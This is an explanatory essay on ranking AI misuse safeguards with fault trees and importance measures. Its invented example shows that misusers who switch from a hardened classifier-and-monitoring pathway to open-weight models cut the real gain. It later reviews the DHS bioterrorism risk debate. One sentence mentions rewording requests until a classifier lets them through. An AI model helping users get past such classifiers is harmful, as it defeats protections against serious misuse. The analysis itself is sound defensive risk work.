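# Ranking AI safeguards when misusers adapt to the defenses

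## Fault trees and importance measures, with an example of AI misuse

Companies that offer AI systems to the public try to stop people from using them to cause harm, for instance to write malware or plan a biological attack. Their safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. They also include account monitoring, in which staff and software look for suspicious patterns of activity and close the accounts that show them. A company with a limited budget has to decide which of these safeguards to improve first.

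Engineers face the same kind of decision about reactors and spacecraft. Their standard method is to draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and attach a probability to each failure. They then calculate importance measures, which quantify how much each failure affects the probability of the accident. In principle, the method is easy to apply to AI misuse. But the standard measures vary one probability at a time and hold the others fixed, whereas people who want to misuse an AI system can change their plans when a safeguard improves.

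### How a fault tree works

Fault tree analysis came out of US aerospace and missile programs in the early 1960s. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early calculation for the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back. This result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted such methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) became its leading guide to fault trees. In AI risk research, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites fault trees as one way to lay out the steps from a dangerous AI capability to a real harm. Murray and colleagues expect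 such models to reveal bottlenecks where safeguards could be targeted.

The analyst starts with the harm, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The top event needs a precise description. The teaching text *Fault tree analysis* rejects "Fire in the plant" as too vague and recommends describing what happens, where and when, such as a collision between two trains on a single track section during normal operation. Below the top event, the analyst writes its immediate causes, then the causes of those causes, and stops at events that need no further breakdown. These are called basic events, and each has its own probability.

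Logic gates connect the levels. An event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below the gate occurs, while an event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. In an example from *Fault tree analysis*, a bicycle loses all braking if there is no friction or if both wheels are spinning, so an OR gate joins those two causes. The second cause requires the front wheel and the rear wheel to be spinning, so an AND gate joins those two events.

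A cut set is any group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of them leaves a group that does not cause the top event. Suppose the analyst of the bicycle treats the three events just named as basic. "No friction" is then a minimal cut set by itself, and "front wheel spinning" and "rear wheel spinning" together form another. "No friction" together with "front wheel spinning" is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because the lack of friction is enough by itself. All the minimal cut sets together cover every way the basic events in the tree can cause the top event.

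The analyst then calculates probabilities from the bottom of the tree up, multiplying those of independent events under an AND gate. A glossary from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrates an accident sequence with a skydiver who dies only if both the main parachute and the reserve fail. If the two failures are independent, the probability of death is the product of their probabilities. If they share a cause, such as a careless packer, that product can be far too low. The analyst then has to multiply the probability that the main parachute fails by the probability that the reserve fails given that the main has failed.

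Fault tree software often estimates the probability of the top event by adding up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that this sum is only an approximation, since it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together, and they advise a more exact method when the sum exceeds 0.1.

### Three pathways to one harm

The following example is an invention. Nobody measured its numbers, which are there to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

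A misuser is a person or group trying to cause harm with the help of an AI system. Each misuser in the example makes one attempt, and the top event is that the attempt succeeds. There are three pathways, meaning complete routes to the harm:

- Pathway 1 uses a safeguarded hosted model, which runs on its developer's own servers. A classifier misses the dangerous request with probability 0.5. Account monitoring misses the misuser with probability 0.8, given that the classifier has missed the request. An attempt succeeds if both miss, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.
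- Pathway 2 uses an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run on their own machines, out of reach of the developer's classifier and monitoring. Attempts succeed with probability 0.30.
- Pathway 3 uses no AI model at all, and attempts succeed with probability 0.10. (People who take it still count as misusers here, since they pursue the same harm and differ only in the means they have.)

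Misusers differ in which pathways they can use, and each takes the available pathway with the best odds. Eighty percent can use any pathway, and they take pathway 1. Another 15% can use only pathway 2 or pathway 3, perhaps because they cannot get an account with the hosted service, and they take pathway 2. The remaining 5% can use only pathway 3.

| Pathway | Share of misusers | Probability that an attempt succeeds | Contribution to the risk |
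|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguarded hosted model | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.320 |
| 2. Open-weight model | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 3. No AI model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.370 |

As a fault tree, this is an OR gate above three AND gates. Each pathway is one minimal cut set. The cut set for pathway 1 has three members: the misuser takes pathway 1, the classifier misses the request, and monitoring misses the misuser. The other two cut sets each have two members: the misuser takes that pathway, and the attempt succeeds.

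The risk per attempt is 0.32 + 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.37. This sum is exact because a misuser who makes one attempt takes one pathway, so no two cut sets can occur together. The risk is well above the level at which Stamatelatos and colleagues advise against simple addition, but here there is no double counting to correct. The usual formula for independent cut sets gives 1 − (1 − 0.32)(1 − 0.045)(1 − 0.005), or about 0.354, which is too low.

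The example omits much of what a full risk model would include. Murray and colleagues build theirs from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of an attack works, and the damage from a successful attack. The example assumes one attempt per misuser and a single kind of harm, which leaves only the probability of success, the quantity that importance measures operate on.

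### Four importance measures

Four measures are commonly used. Q is the probability of the top event, and q is the probability of the basic event under study. Q₁ is the value of Q when the basic event is certain (q = 1), and Q₀ is the value when it never happens (q = 0). For the classifier miss, Q₁ = 0.80 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.69, where 0.05 is the combined contribution of pathways 2 and 3, which the classifier does not affect. Q₀ = 0.05, because no attempt on pathway 1 can succeed if the classifier never misses.

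**Birnbaum importance** = ∂Q/∂q = Q₁ − Q₀

This is the rate at which the risk changes as the probability of the event changes. The statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed it in 1969. Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events* shows why this derivative equals a difference. The event either occurs or does not, so Q = q × Q₁ + (1 − q) × Q₀, which is a straight line in q with slope Q₁ − Q₀. For the classifier miss, the slope is 0.69 − 0.05 = 0.64. Reducing the miss probability from 0.5 to 0.4 would lower the risk by 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064, and reducing it from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower the risk by 0.16, from 0.37 to 0.21.

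The Birnbaum importance of an event does not depend on the event's probability q, which Haugen and Rausand regard as a possible weakness. An event that almost never happens can score very high, even though preventing it would remove hardly any risk.

**Fussell-Vesely importance** = (sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets that contain the event) / Q

This is the share of the risk that involves the event. More precisely, it is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. The sum in the formula generally approximates this probability, but in the example it is exact because the pathways exclude one another. The classifier miss belongs only to the cut set for pathway 1, so its value is 0.32 / 0.37, or about 0.86. This means that about 86 of every 100 successful attempts got past the classifier.

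**Risk reduction worth** = Q / Q₀

This is the factor by which the risk would fall if the event never happened. For the classifier miss it is 0.37 / 0.05 = 7.4.

**Risk achievement worth** = Q₁ / Q

This is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event were certain to happen. For the classifier miss, which would be certain if the classifier were switched off, the factor is 0.69 / 0.37, or about 1.86.

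*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends using risk reduction worth to choose what to improve and risk achievement worth to choose what to maintain most carefully. A component that works almost perfectly may have little room for improvement, even if neglecting it would raise the risk more than neglecting any other component.

Risk reduction worth equals 1 / (1 − Fussell-Vesely importance) (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014, *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*), so the two measures contain the same information and always rank events in the same order. For the classifier miss, the less rounded Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.865 again gives a risk reduction worth of 7.4.

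The literature does not always define these measures consistently, as Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory*. Some analysts express the two worths as differences, Q − Q₀ and Q₁ − Q, which add up to Birnbaum importance (in the example, 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64). The ratio form of risk achievement worth is more widely used, according to Borgonovo and Smith (2012) in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*.

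### The ranking an analyst would draw

The same arithmetic gives values for the other basic events.

| Basic event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses the request | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 7.4 | 1.86 |
| Monitoring misses the misuser | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 7.4 | 1.22 |
| Attempt with the open-weight model succeeds | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
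| Attempt without an AI model succeeds | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.12 |

An analyst deciding what to improve would put the classifier first, account monitoring second, measures against misuse of the open-weight model a distant third, and measures against attempts without AI last. Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth rank the classifier and monitoring equally, because their failures are in the same cut set and a perfect version of either safeguard would close pathway 1. Halving either miss probability would also lower the risk by the same amount. Birnbaum importance ranks the classifier higher, because cutting its miss probability by 0.1 lowers the risk by 0.064, while the same cut for monitoring lowers it by only 0.04. Which comparison is more useful depends on what improvements cost, which none of the four measures includes.

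Risk achievement worth gives a slightly different order, with the open-weight model above monitoring. Monitoring already misses four misusers in five, so losing it would not increase the risk much. This ranking is a reason to maintain the classifier, but not an argument against improving monitoring.

Nuclear operators use such numbers to sort plant components into categories. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) reports one set of thresholds, under which a component is highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1, if its risk achievement worth exceeds 100, or if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. By that rule, everything in the table except the attempt without AI would be highly significant, though the open-weight model would only just qualify.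 But the thresholds come from plants where the top event is very rare. With a baseline risk of 0.37, risk achievement worth cannot exceed 1 / 0.37, or about 2.7, for any safeguard. Even for reactors, the committee considers the choice of thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and it wants an expert panel that knows the limits of the measures to make the final classification.

Analysts still have some reason to trust a ranking when their data are poor. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past fault trees, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the risk, and importances often differed by orders of magnitude, so errors in the inputs hardly affected the order. The ranking in the example is also somewhat robust. If the classifier actually missed only one request in ten, and the shares of misusers stayed the same, pathway 1 would still contribute more to the risk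 (0.064) than pathway 2 (0.045).

### Why the other probabilities stay fixed

That calculation, like every number in the table, is based on a fixed 80/15/5 split of misusers. For example, the risk reduction worth of 7.4 is calculated as if 80% of misusers would still go to the hosted model and fail against a perfect classifier, although all of them could use an open-weight model instead. Fixed-probability importance is importance calculated this way, with every other probability held constant, including the misusers' choice of pathway.

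Analysts normally calculate all four measures under this condition. For Birnbaum importance, Haugen and Rausand state that the differentiation assumes the probabilities of the other basic events are constant. Borgonovo and Smith point out that the common measures all use a model with its parameters fixed at their nominal values. They also describe the shortcut that standard software takes for risk achievement worth, which sets one probability to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. This is correct if the events are independent. Otherwise, the analyst has to replace the other probabilities with the values they would have once the event has occurred.

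For pumps and valves, constant probabilities are usually a sensible starting point. The NRC glossary treats each way a component can fail, such as a pump failing to start or failing to keep running, as a basic event with its own probability. Analysts take these probabilities from past missions, laboratory tests, suppliers' data and reliability handbooks. The standard calculation assumes a constant failure rate, with no early defects or wear. A pump's chance of failing depends on its design, age and operating conditions.

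Engineers know of exceptions. One manufacturing defect can disable several identical valves at once, and fault tree analysts have methods for such common causes. A redesign can also alter how the parts interact, so the 1981 handbook by Vesely and colleagues calls for a new analysis whenever the system changes as a result of the previous one. Deliberate action gets much less attention. *Fault tree analysis* lists sabotage with earthquakes and lightning as external stresses that an analyst may include or leave out when drawing the system's boundary. For the machinery inside that boundary, the assumption has a sound physical basis. A better valve in one cooling line does not normally change how often a pump in another line fails to start, so the failure rate that engineers recorded before the upgrade remains a fair estimate after it.

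## Why fixed probabilities overstate the gain from hardening one pathway

Suppose the company follows the ranking and spends its budget on improving the classifier, which then misses one dangerous request in twenty instead of one in two. Account monitoring still misses four in five of the misusers who get past the classifier, so an attempt on pathway 1 now succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, down from 0.40. Improving a safeguard so that attempts along its pathway succeed less often is called hardening.

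If the shares of misusers stay at 80/15/5, the residual risk (the probability of the top event after the improvement) is 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.045 + 0.005 = 0.082. The original risk was 0.37, so the gain is 0.288, more than three-quarters of it.

But the 80% took pathway 1 because it gave them the best odds, and it no longer does. All of them can use pathway 2, an open-weight model, where attempts succeed with probability 0.30. If they all move, 95% of misusers take pathway 2, and the residual risk is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.29. The gain is then only 0.08, so the calculation with fixed shares overstated it by a factor of 3.6.

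The company might not learn this from its own records. Before the change, 32 of every 100 attempts succeeded through the hosted model. Now none do, because misusers no longer try it. But 24 of every 100 attempts now succeed through an open-weight model, on machines the company cannot monitor.

Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, describes a similar gap between private and public benefit. In Bier's example, a technology makes buildings invulnerable to terrorists but costs so much that only buildings of more than 100 storeys install it. Their owners are safer, but society gains very little if attackers turn to buildings of 99 storeys. Bier likewise argues that screening shipping containers at the ports that ship 80% of those entering the United States may achieve nothing if attackers can use the ports that ship the other 20%. In computer security, Musman and Turner (2018), in *A Game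 Oriented Approach to Minimizing Cybersecurity Risk*, warn that a defender who blocks only the most obvious attack paths leaves attackers free to take the next most promising one.

### When only some misusers move

In practice, some misusers would probably move and others would stay. The displacement fraction, d, is the share of misusers on a hardened pathway who move to another one. Those who stay on pathway 1 succeed with probability 0.04, and those who move to pathway 2 succeed with probability 0.30. The average for the whole group is 0.04 + d × (0.30 − 0.04), compared with 0.40 before. The group makes up 80% of misusers, and nothing changes for the other 20%, so:

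**Gain** = 0.8 × [(0.40 − 0.04) − d × (0.30 − 0.04)]

| Displacement fraction d | Residual risk | Gain | Gain as a share of the fixed-share prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.082 | 0.288 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.184 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.080 | 28% |

A misuser who stays loses 0.36 of success probability, while one who moves loses only 0.10.

The same formula works for any pathway if the analyst substitutes the share of misusers on it, its success probability before and after hardening, and the success probability of displaced misusers on their new pathway. This last number matters as much as d. If open-weight models did not exist and the 80% had to fall back on pathway 3, which has a success probability of 0.10, the gain under full displacement would be 0.8 × (0.36 − 0.06) = 0.24. This is three times the gain from the same classifier when open-weight models are available. If open-weight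 models were as useful to misusers as the hosted model was before hardening, full displacement would reduce the gain to zero.

The displacement fraction d also varies with how much a pathway is hardened, so an analyst cannot measure it once and reuse it. In the example, d is 0 while pathway 1 has the best odds and jumps to 1 when pathway 2 overtakes it, because the 80% all have the same options and judge them alike. Real misusers differ more. In Bier's model, attackers value targets differently and the defender does not know their valuations, so the probability of an attack on a target falls gradually as its defenses improve relative to those of the alternative. By that logic, a value of d measured after slightly tightening a classifier would be too low for a severe tightening.

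The success probability of displaced misusers is also easy to get wrong, because the people already on a pathway may differ from those who would join it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, demonstrate this with invented attack records:

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
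| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who sees only the bottom row would harden type A and expect anyone who moved to type B to fail most of the time. Yet type B is easier for both groups. It looks harder in the totals because ordinary attackers, who usually fail at everything, make nearly all the type B attempts. If the defender pushes elite attackers out of type A, their success rate nearly doubles. (The 91% comes from only 11 attempts, too few to rely on in real records, but the defender in the example does not even know that there are two groups.)

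The 0.30 for pathway 2 could mislead in the same way, since it describes the 15% of misusers who cannot use the hosted model. The 80% might do better or worse with an open-weight model. If their probability of success were 0.38, the gain under full displacement would shrink to 0.016, and if it were 0.20, the gain would be 0.16.

### Staying put is always an option

The fixed-share prediction in the example is too optimistic for every value of d above 0. Whatever the numbers, if misusers switch pathways only to raise their chance of success, the residual risk is never below the fixed-share prediction.

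To prove this, let f be the probability that a given misuser would succeed after the change by staying on their old pathway. The fixed-share prediction is the average of f over all misusers, because it keeps everyone on their old pathway. That pathway is still available when misusers choose again, so they leave it only for a better chance of success than f. Each misuser therefore succeeds with probability at least f, and the residual risk, which is the average of these probabilities, is at least the fixed-share prediction.

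The proof requires misusers to avoid moving to a worse pathway, but not to find the best one. It allows misusers to differ in skill, and therefore in their odds on the same pathway. It also holds if the company changes several safeguards at once, or if a safeguard gets worse.

The claim that fixed probabilities overstate the gain relies on three premises: that a success does equal harm on every pathway, that nobody gives up, and that misusers judge their chances correctly. If successes on the new pathway do more harm, the fixed-share prediction is even further off, and if they do much less harm, it can be too pessimistic. It can also be too pessimistic if some misusers give up, that is, make no attempt because no available pathway is worth trying. If all of the 80% gave up, the residual risk would be 0.05 rather than the predicted 0.082.

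Misusers' misjudgments can push the result in either direction. Suppose the company reduces the success probability on pathway 1 only to 0.35, but misusers come to believe that the classifier is almost perfect and all move to pathway 2. The fixed-share prediction is 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.33, but the actual risk is 0.29. By switching, the misusers lowered their own chances of success, so the classifier's reputation reduced the risk more than its performance alone would have. If misusers never learn that the classifier has improved, they don't switch pathways and the fixed-share prediction is exactly right.

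The more dangerous mistake is overlooking a better pathway before the safeguard improves, because hardening the pathway misusers already use may lead them to find the better one, which would raise the risk. If they were already using their best pathway, hardening cannot raise the risk, because no pathway is better afterwards than the best one was before. The elite attackers in Brown and Cox's example similarly make nearly all their attempts with the type of attack at which they succeed less often. Brown and Cox do not explain why, though cost or opportunity could be the reason. If hardening moved all the elite attempts to type B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to almost 50%.

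The proof doesn't cover two other kinds of behavior. Some attackers, such as the hackers Bier mentions who take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, prefer difficult targets. They might move towards a hardened pathway and fail there more often. Misusers may also work harder on the same pathway, for example by rewording a request until the classifier lets it through, in which case the 0.04 is itself too low.

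### Small and large improvements

The fixed-share prediction is not always wrong. Let p be the success probability on pathway 1. With fixed shares, the risk is 0.8 × p + 0.05. If the 80% always take the better of pathways 1 and 2, it is:

**Risk** = 0.8 × (the larger of p and 0.30) + 0.05

| Success probability on pathway 1 | Risk with fixed shares | Risk with switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.370 | 0.370 |
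| 0.35 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| 0.30 | 0.290 | 0.290 |
| 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.290 |
| 0.10 | 0.130 | 0.290 |
| 0.04 | 0.082 | 0.290 |
| 0.00 | 0.050 | 0.290 |

The two columns agree until pathway 1 is no better than pathway 2. All of the gain comes as p falls from 0.40 to 0.30, which for the classifier means reducing the miss probability from 0.5 to 0.375. Reducing it further, to 0.05 or even zero, doesn't help against these misusers unless something also lowers their chance of success on pathway 2.

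This is why Birnbaum importance is accurate for small changes. Cutting the classifier's miss probability from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the risk by the predicted 0.064, because pathway 1 then succeeds with probability 0.32, which is still the highest success probability available to the 80%. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the risk by only 0.08 instead of the predicted 0.16, because the misusers leave pathway 1 once the miss probability falls below 0.375.

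Laitonen and Niemelä write the risk as aX + b, where X is the probability of an event, a is its Birnbaum importance, and b is the contribution of the cut sets that do not contain it. If the event is a pump failure, b does not change with X. If it is misuse through pathway 1, b stays constant only until that pathway becomes the worse option, when its users switch to other pathways and add to b. In the example, b jumps from 0.05 to 0.29 and a falls to zero.

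As p falls, the risk under switching therefore falls in a straight line, then bends and becomes flat. The fixed-share prediction extends the sloping part of the line to p = 0, so it is accurate near the starting point but underestimates the risk beyond the bend. The distance from the starting point to the bend is the gap between the best pathway and the next best, so the prediction is reliable over a wider range when that gap is larger. If pathway 1 already succeeded with probability 0.30, the gap would be zero. Birnbaum importance would still be 0.64, but no improvement to the classifier would reduce the risk once misusers responded.

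Fixed probabilities cause the largest errors in measures that set an event's probability to zero, because that is the largest possible reduction. The classifier's risk reduction worth falls from 7.4 with fixed shares to 0.37 / 0.29, or about 1.3, with switching. Fussell-Vesely importance also overstates the gain if an analyst uses it as a forecast. A perfect classifier would lower the risk by only 22%, even though 86% of successful attempts got past the classifier, because most of the people behind those attempts would succeed some other way.

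Attack trees, which are used in computer security, allow for this. They resemble fault trees, but their events are an attacker's steps instead of component failures. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, show that the two have the same structure but that analysts calculate probabilities differently at an OR gate. In a fault tree, they calculate the probability that at least one event below the gate occurs, while in an attack tree they usually take only the largest probability, since an attacker may try just the most promising option. For one small diagram, the first method gives 0.455 and the second gives 0.35. Taking the largest value produces the same bend as in the example, because improving the defenses on the attacker's best branch helps only until another branch is equally good.

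### The opposite error

Fixed shares also understate the danger of neglecting an unpopular pathway. Suppose that attempts with an open-weight model became certain to succeed, as in the calculation of risk achievement worth. With fixed shares, this would affect only the 15% of attempts already on pathway 2, and the risk would be 0.32 + 0.15 + 0.005 = 0.475. Dividing by the original risk of 0.37 gives a risk achievement worth of 1.28. With switching, the 80% on the most popular pathway would also move to pathway 2, so the risk would be 0.95 + 0.005 = 0.955 and the risk achievement worth would be 2.58.

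Misusers' choice of pathway depends on how well each pathway works, so Borgonovo and Smith's warning about the software shortcut applies here. The shortcut gives 1.28 instead of the correct 2.58.

Repeating the calculation for every basic event in the example gives the following values.

| Basic event | Risk reduction worth, fixed shares | Risk reduction worth, switching | Risk achievement worth, fixed shares | Risk achievement worth, switching |
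|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses the request | 7.4 | 1.28 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Monitoring misses the misuser | 7.4 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Attempt with the open-weight model succeeds | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.28 | 2.58 |
| Attempt without an AI model succeeds | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 2.70 |

When misusers can switch pathways, the ranking by risk reduction worth stays the same, although the classifier's large lead almost disappears. The ranking by risk achievement worth changes much more. Pathway 3, the attempt without AI, moves from last place to first because every misuser in the example can take it, and all of them would if it were certain to work. Switching makes risk achievement worth depend on how many people could use a pathway, rather than how many use it now.

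The error also appears with changes smaller than a jump to certain success. If a more capable open-weight model raised the success probability on pathway 2 from 0.30 to 0.50, the risk would rise by 0.03 with fixed shares and by 0.11 with switching. A rise from 0.30 to 0.39 would cause no switching, since pathway 1 would still be slightly better. An analyst tracking how many misusers use open-weight models would therefore see nothing unusual until the pathway was about to become the main one.

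Updating the shares after each change does not remove the problem. Even for machines, an improvement can change the ranking. Laitonen and Niemelä describe a pipe with one pump and one valve, in which the pipe accounts for about 0.1% of the risk. Adding a second pump and valve in parallel makes the system far safer, and the unchanged pipe then accounts for 47% of the remaining risk. An engineer can find the new ranking by rerunning the calculation with the same failure probabilities.

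An analyst who did this for AI misuse would also need new shares. Suppose the company has hardened pathway 1 to 0.04, all of the 80% have moved to pathway 2, and the analyst enters the new shares of 0/95/5. Switching off the classifier would raise the risk from 0.29 to 0.69, because attempts on pathway 1 would succeed with probability 0.8 and the 80% would come back. But every measure now rates the classifier as worthless, because it has kept misusers away from pathway 1 and the share there is 0. Its risk achievement worth is exactly 1, which suggests that switching it off would not raise the risk.

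### How the ranking can reverse

Switching can also change which safeguard the company should choose. Suppose instead of improving the classifier, it could pay for a check that stops a quarter of attempts on every pathway, perhaps at the suppliers of a material that all versions of the attack require. The success probabilities on the three pathways would fall to 0.30, 0.225 and 0.075. Their order would stay the same, so no misuser would have a reason to switch. The gain would therefore be a quarter of 0.37, or 0.0925.

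This is far less than the 0.288 gained by hardening pathway 1 if shares are fixed, but more than the 0.08 gained under full switching. To match the hardened classifier, a check on every pathway would have to stop 78% of attempts if misusers never switched, and only 22% if they all did.

The ranking reverses in this example only if almost everyone on pathway 1 switches. Setting the displacement formula equal to 0.0925 gives d = 0.94, so hardening would still be the better choice if one in ten of those misusers stayed. The threshold is lower for less drastic hardening. If the company could only reduce the success probability on pathway 1 to 0.20, the fixed-share gain would be 0.16, and the check would be better once 84% of the misusers on that pathway moved. The comparison also assumes that no pathway avoids the check. If some misusers could make the material themselves, they would have a fourth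 pathway and could switch to it to avoid the check.

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security ranked biological threats with a model that treated terrorists' decisions as random events. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 2008 US National Research Council review, criticized the model because the probabilities of those decisions did not depend on an attack's potential consequences. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) then compared the standard treatment of uncertain hazards with a model of a bioterrorist who adapts to the defenses. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell says the standard treatment is inappropriate for adversaries' decisions because it can produce a different ranking and may underestimate the risk.

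## Whether a misuser's choices can be given probabilities at all

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 biological threat assessment started a dispute among risk analysts that lasted several years. Critics thought it was a mistake to assign a probability to a terrorist's decision the way an engineer assigns one to a pump failure. Defenders replied that a probability only expresses what an analyst currently believes, so a decision can have one like anything else. The dispute also applies to the 80/15/5 split in the AI example, which assigns probabilities to other people's decisions.

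The Department of Homeland Security's assessment of biological threats used an event tree, which starts from a first event and branches through what could follow. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the tree had 17 stages. Most were decisions by terrorists, such as which of eight types of target to attack and which of 28 biological agents to use. Experts supplied probabilities for the options at each stage, and the model combined these probabilities with estimated deaths to rank the 28 agents.

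Behind such models is a formula that analysts often use for terrorism risk:

**Risk** = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

The threat, P(A), is the probability of an attack. The vulnerability, P(S | A), is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs. C is the consequence of a successful attack, for instance the number of deaths. In the AI example, the threat is the share of misusers on a pathway, the vulnerability is the probability that their attempts succeed, and the consequence is the same for every pathway.

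For one kind of attack with a known consequence, the formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. The dispute is about where P(A) comes from and whether any of the numbers still hold after the defender changes something.

### The case for attack probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) gave the fullest defense in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They accept that P(A) is the hardest term to estimate, because it requires knowing what terrorists want and can do. But they argue that every probability is conditional on the assessor's current knowledge. An engineer's estimate for a valve assumes certain operating conditions, just as an intelligence analyst's estimate for an attack assumes the group's present aims and the defenses now in place. The analyst's assumptions are harder to spell out, but in their view the two kinds of conditioning are not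 fundamentally different.

The figures therefore need revising when the defenses change, as Ezell and colleagues say. In one of their examples, analysts expect equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles to deter terrorists from using such missiles at all. An analyst who followed the advice to revise would change the 80/15/5 split after hardening the classifier. However, Ezell and colleagues would show decision makers both the original and the revised figures. They consider it next to impossible to find out whether terrorists have noticed a new defense and changed their plans in response.

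They also think experts can supply usable numbers. Few people could state the probability that a given group will attack the United States with nuclear material within ten years. It is easier to judge whether a "dirty bomb" made from hospital material is more likely than an improvised nuclear device, since the nuclear device is technically much harder to build. Governments already act on intelligence judgments about likelihood, but these are expressed in words. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, while the State Department had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the others who wrote the estimate what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favor to 80 to 20 against.

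Some of the people who had worked on the same estimate put the odds of an attack at four to one in favor, while others put them at four to one against. Writing down numbers was useful because it exposed a disagreement that the words had hidden, but the example gives little reason to trust the numbers themselves.

Ezell and colleagues would use event trees to organize the very large number of possible attacks and establish a baseline. They do not claim that event trees are sufficient, and would use other models of the adversary alongside them. An analyst can treat both sides' choices as uncertain events, treat one side as making the best decision it can and the other as uncertain, or treat both as decision makers, as in a game. Ezell and colleagues see advantages and drawbacks in each approach.

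### The reply to the Research Council

The US National Research Council's committee held that the probability of an attacker's decision should come from an analysis of the attacker's aims rather than simply from experts' estimates. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the committee, proposed three kinds of model that work this way, including one in which the defender prepares for the attacker's most damaging response.

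They also offered an analogy with the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of airliners as weapons. Multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant, although the terrorists had chosen what suited their aims. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because any detailed sequence of events has a small probability, including the one that happens, and a risk model adds up the contributions of many sequences. If the total was too low, the experts either gave the wrong probabilities or left out some sequences.

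DHS (2008) rejected the committee's criticism on two main grounds. The first was that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had accepted that this was possible. It may be true of the baseline probabilities, but to choose between defenses, the department needs to know how the probabilities would change if it bought each one. A single estimate does not contain that information, however carefully the analyst thought about the terrorists.

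The department's other objection is stronger. The committee's models assume that attackers know which option would do the most damage and choose it. But a biological attack involves many steps whose effects are hard to foresee, and even the US government's models cannot always predict the outcome. The committee's models would therefore need to use the consequences that terrorists expect, and DHS argued that this information is even harder to obtain than the experts' probabilities. AI misusers can also misjudge their chances of success, so predicting their choices from their true chances may give the wrong answer.

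DHS (2008) also attached a poll of seven prominent risk and decision analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic methods and event trees are useful for terrorism risk, while Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes had reservations about relying on them exclusively. The poll shows little more than that the committee's position was contested. Ezell and a colleague conducted it to support their own technical note, and they asked about the methods in general because not all seven analysts knew the 2006 assessment.

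The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a position between these two. It concluded that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is an inadequate way to calculate terrorism risk, because the three depend on one another. It accepted that analysts could in principle estimate conditional probabilities and multiply those, but did not accept that this would capture how a choice affecting one factor feeds back into the others. It recommended exploring alternatives to fixed probabilities, but acknowledged that full game-theoretic methods were not ready for realistically complex problems.

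### Attackers who read the ranking

Brown and Cox argued against the claim that conditioning works the same way for terrorists as for machines by constructing small counterexamples. Brown had served on the committee that criticized the 2006 assessment.

In one case, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker carries out the third attack, avoiding the top two because the defender may be prepared for them and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to work. The ranking is self-defeating because, whatever order the experts choose, the attacks at the top never happen.

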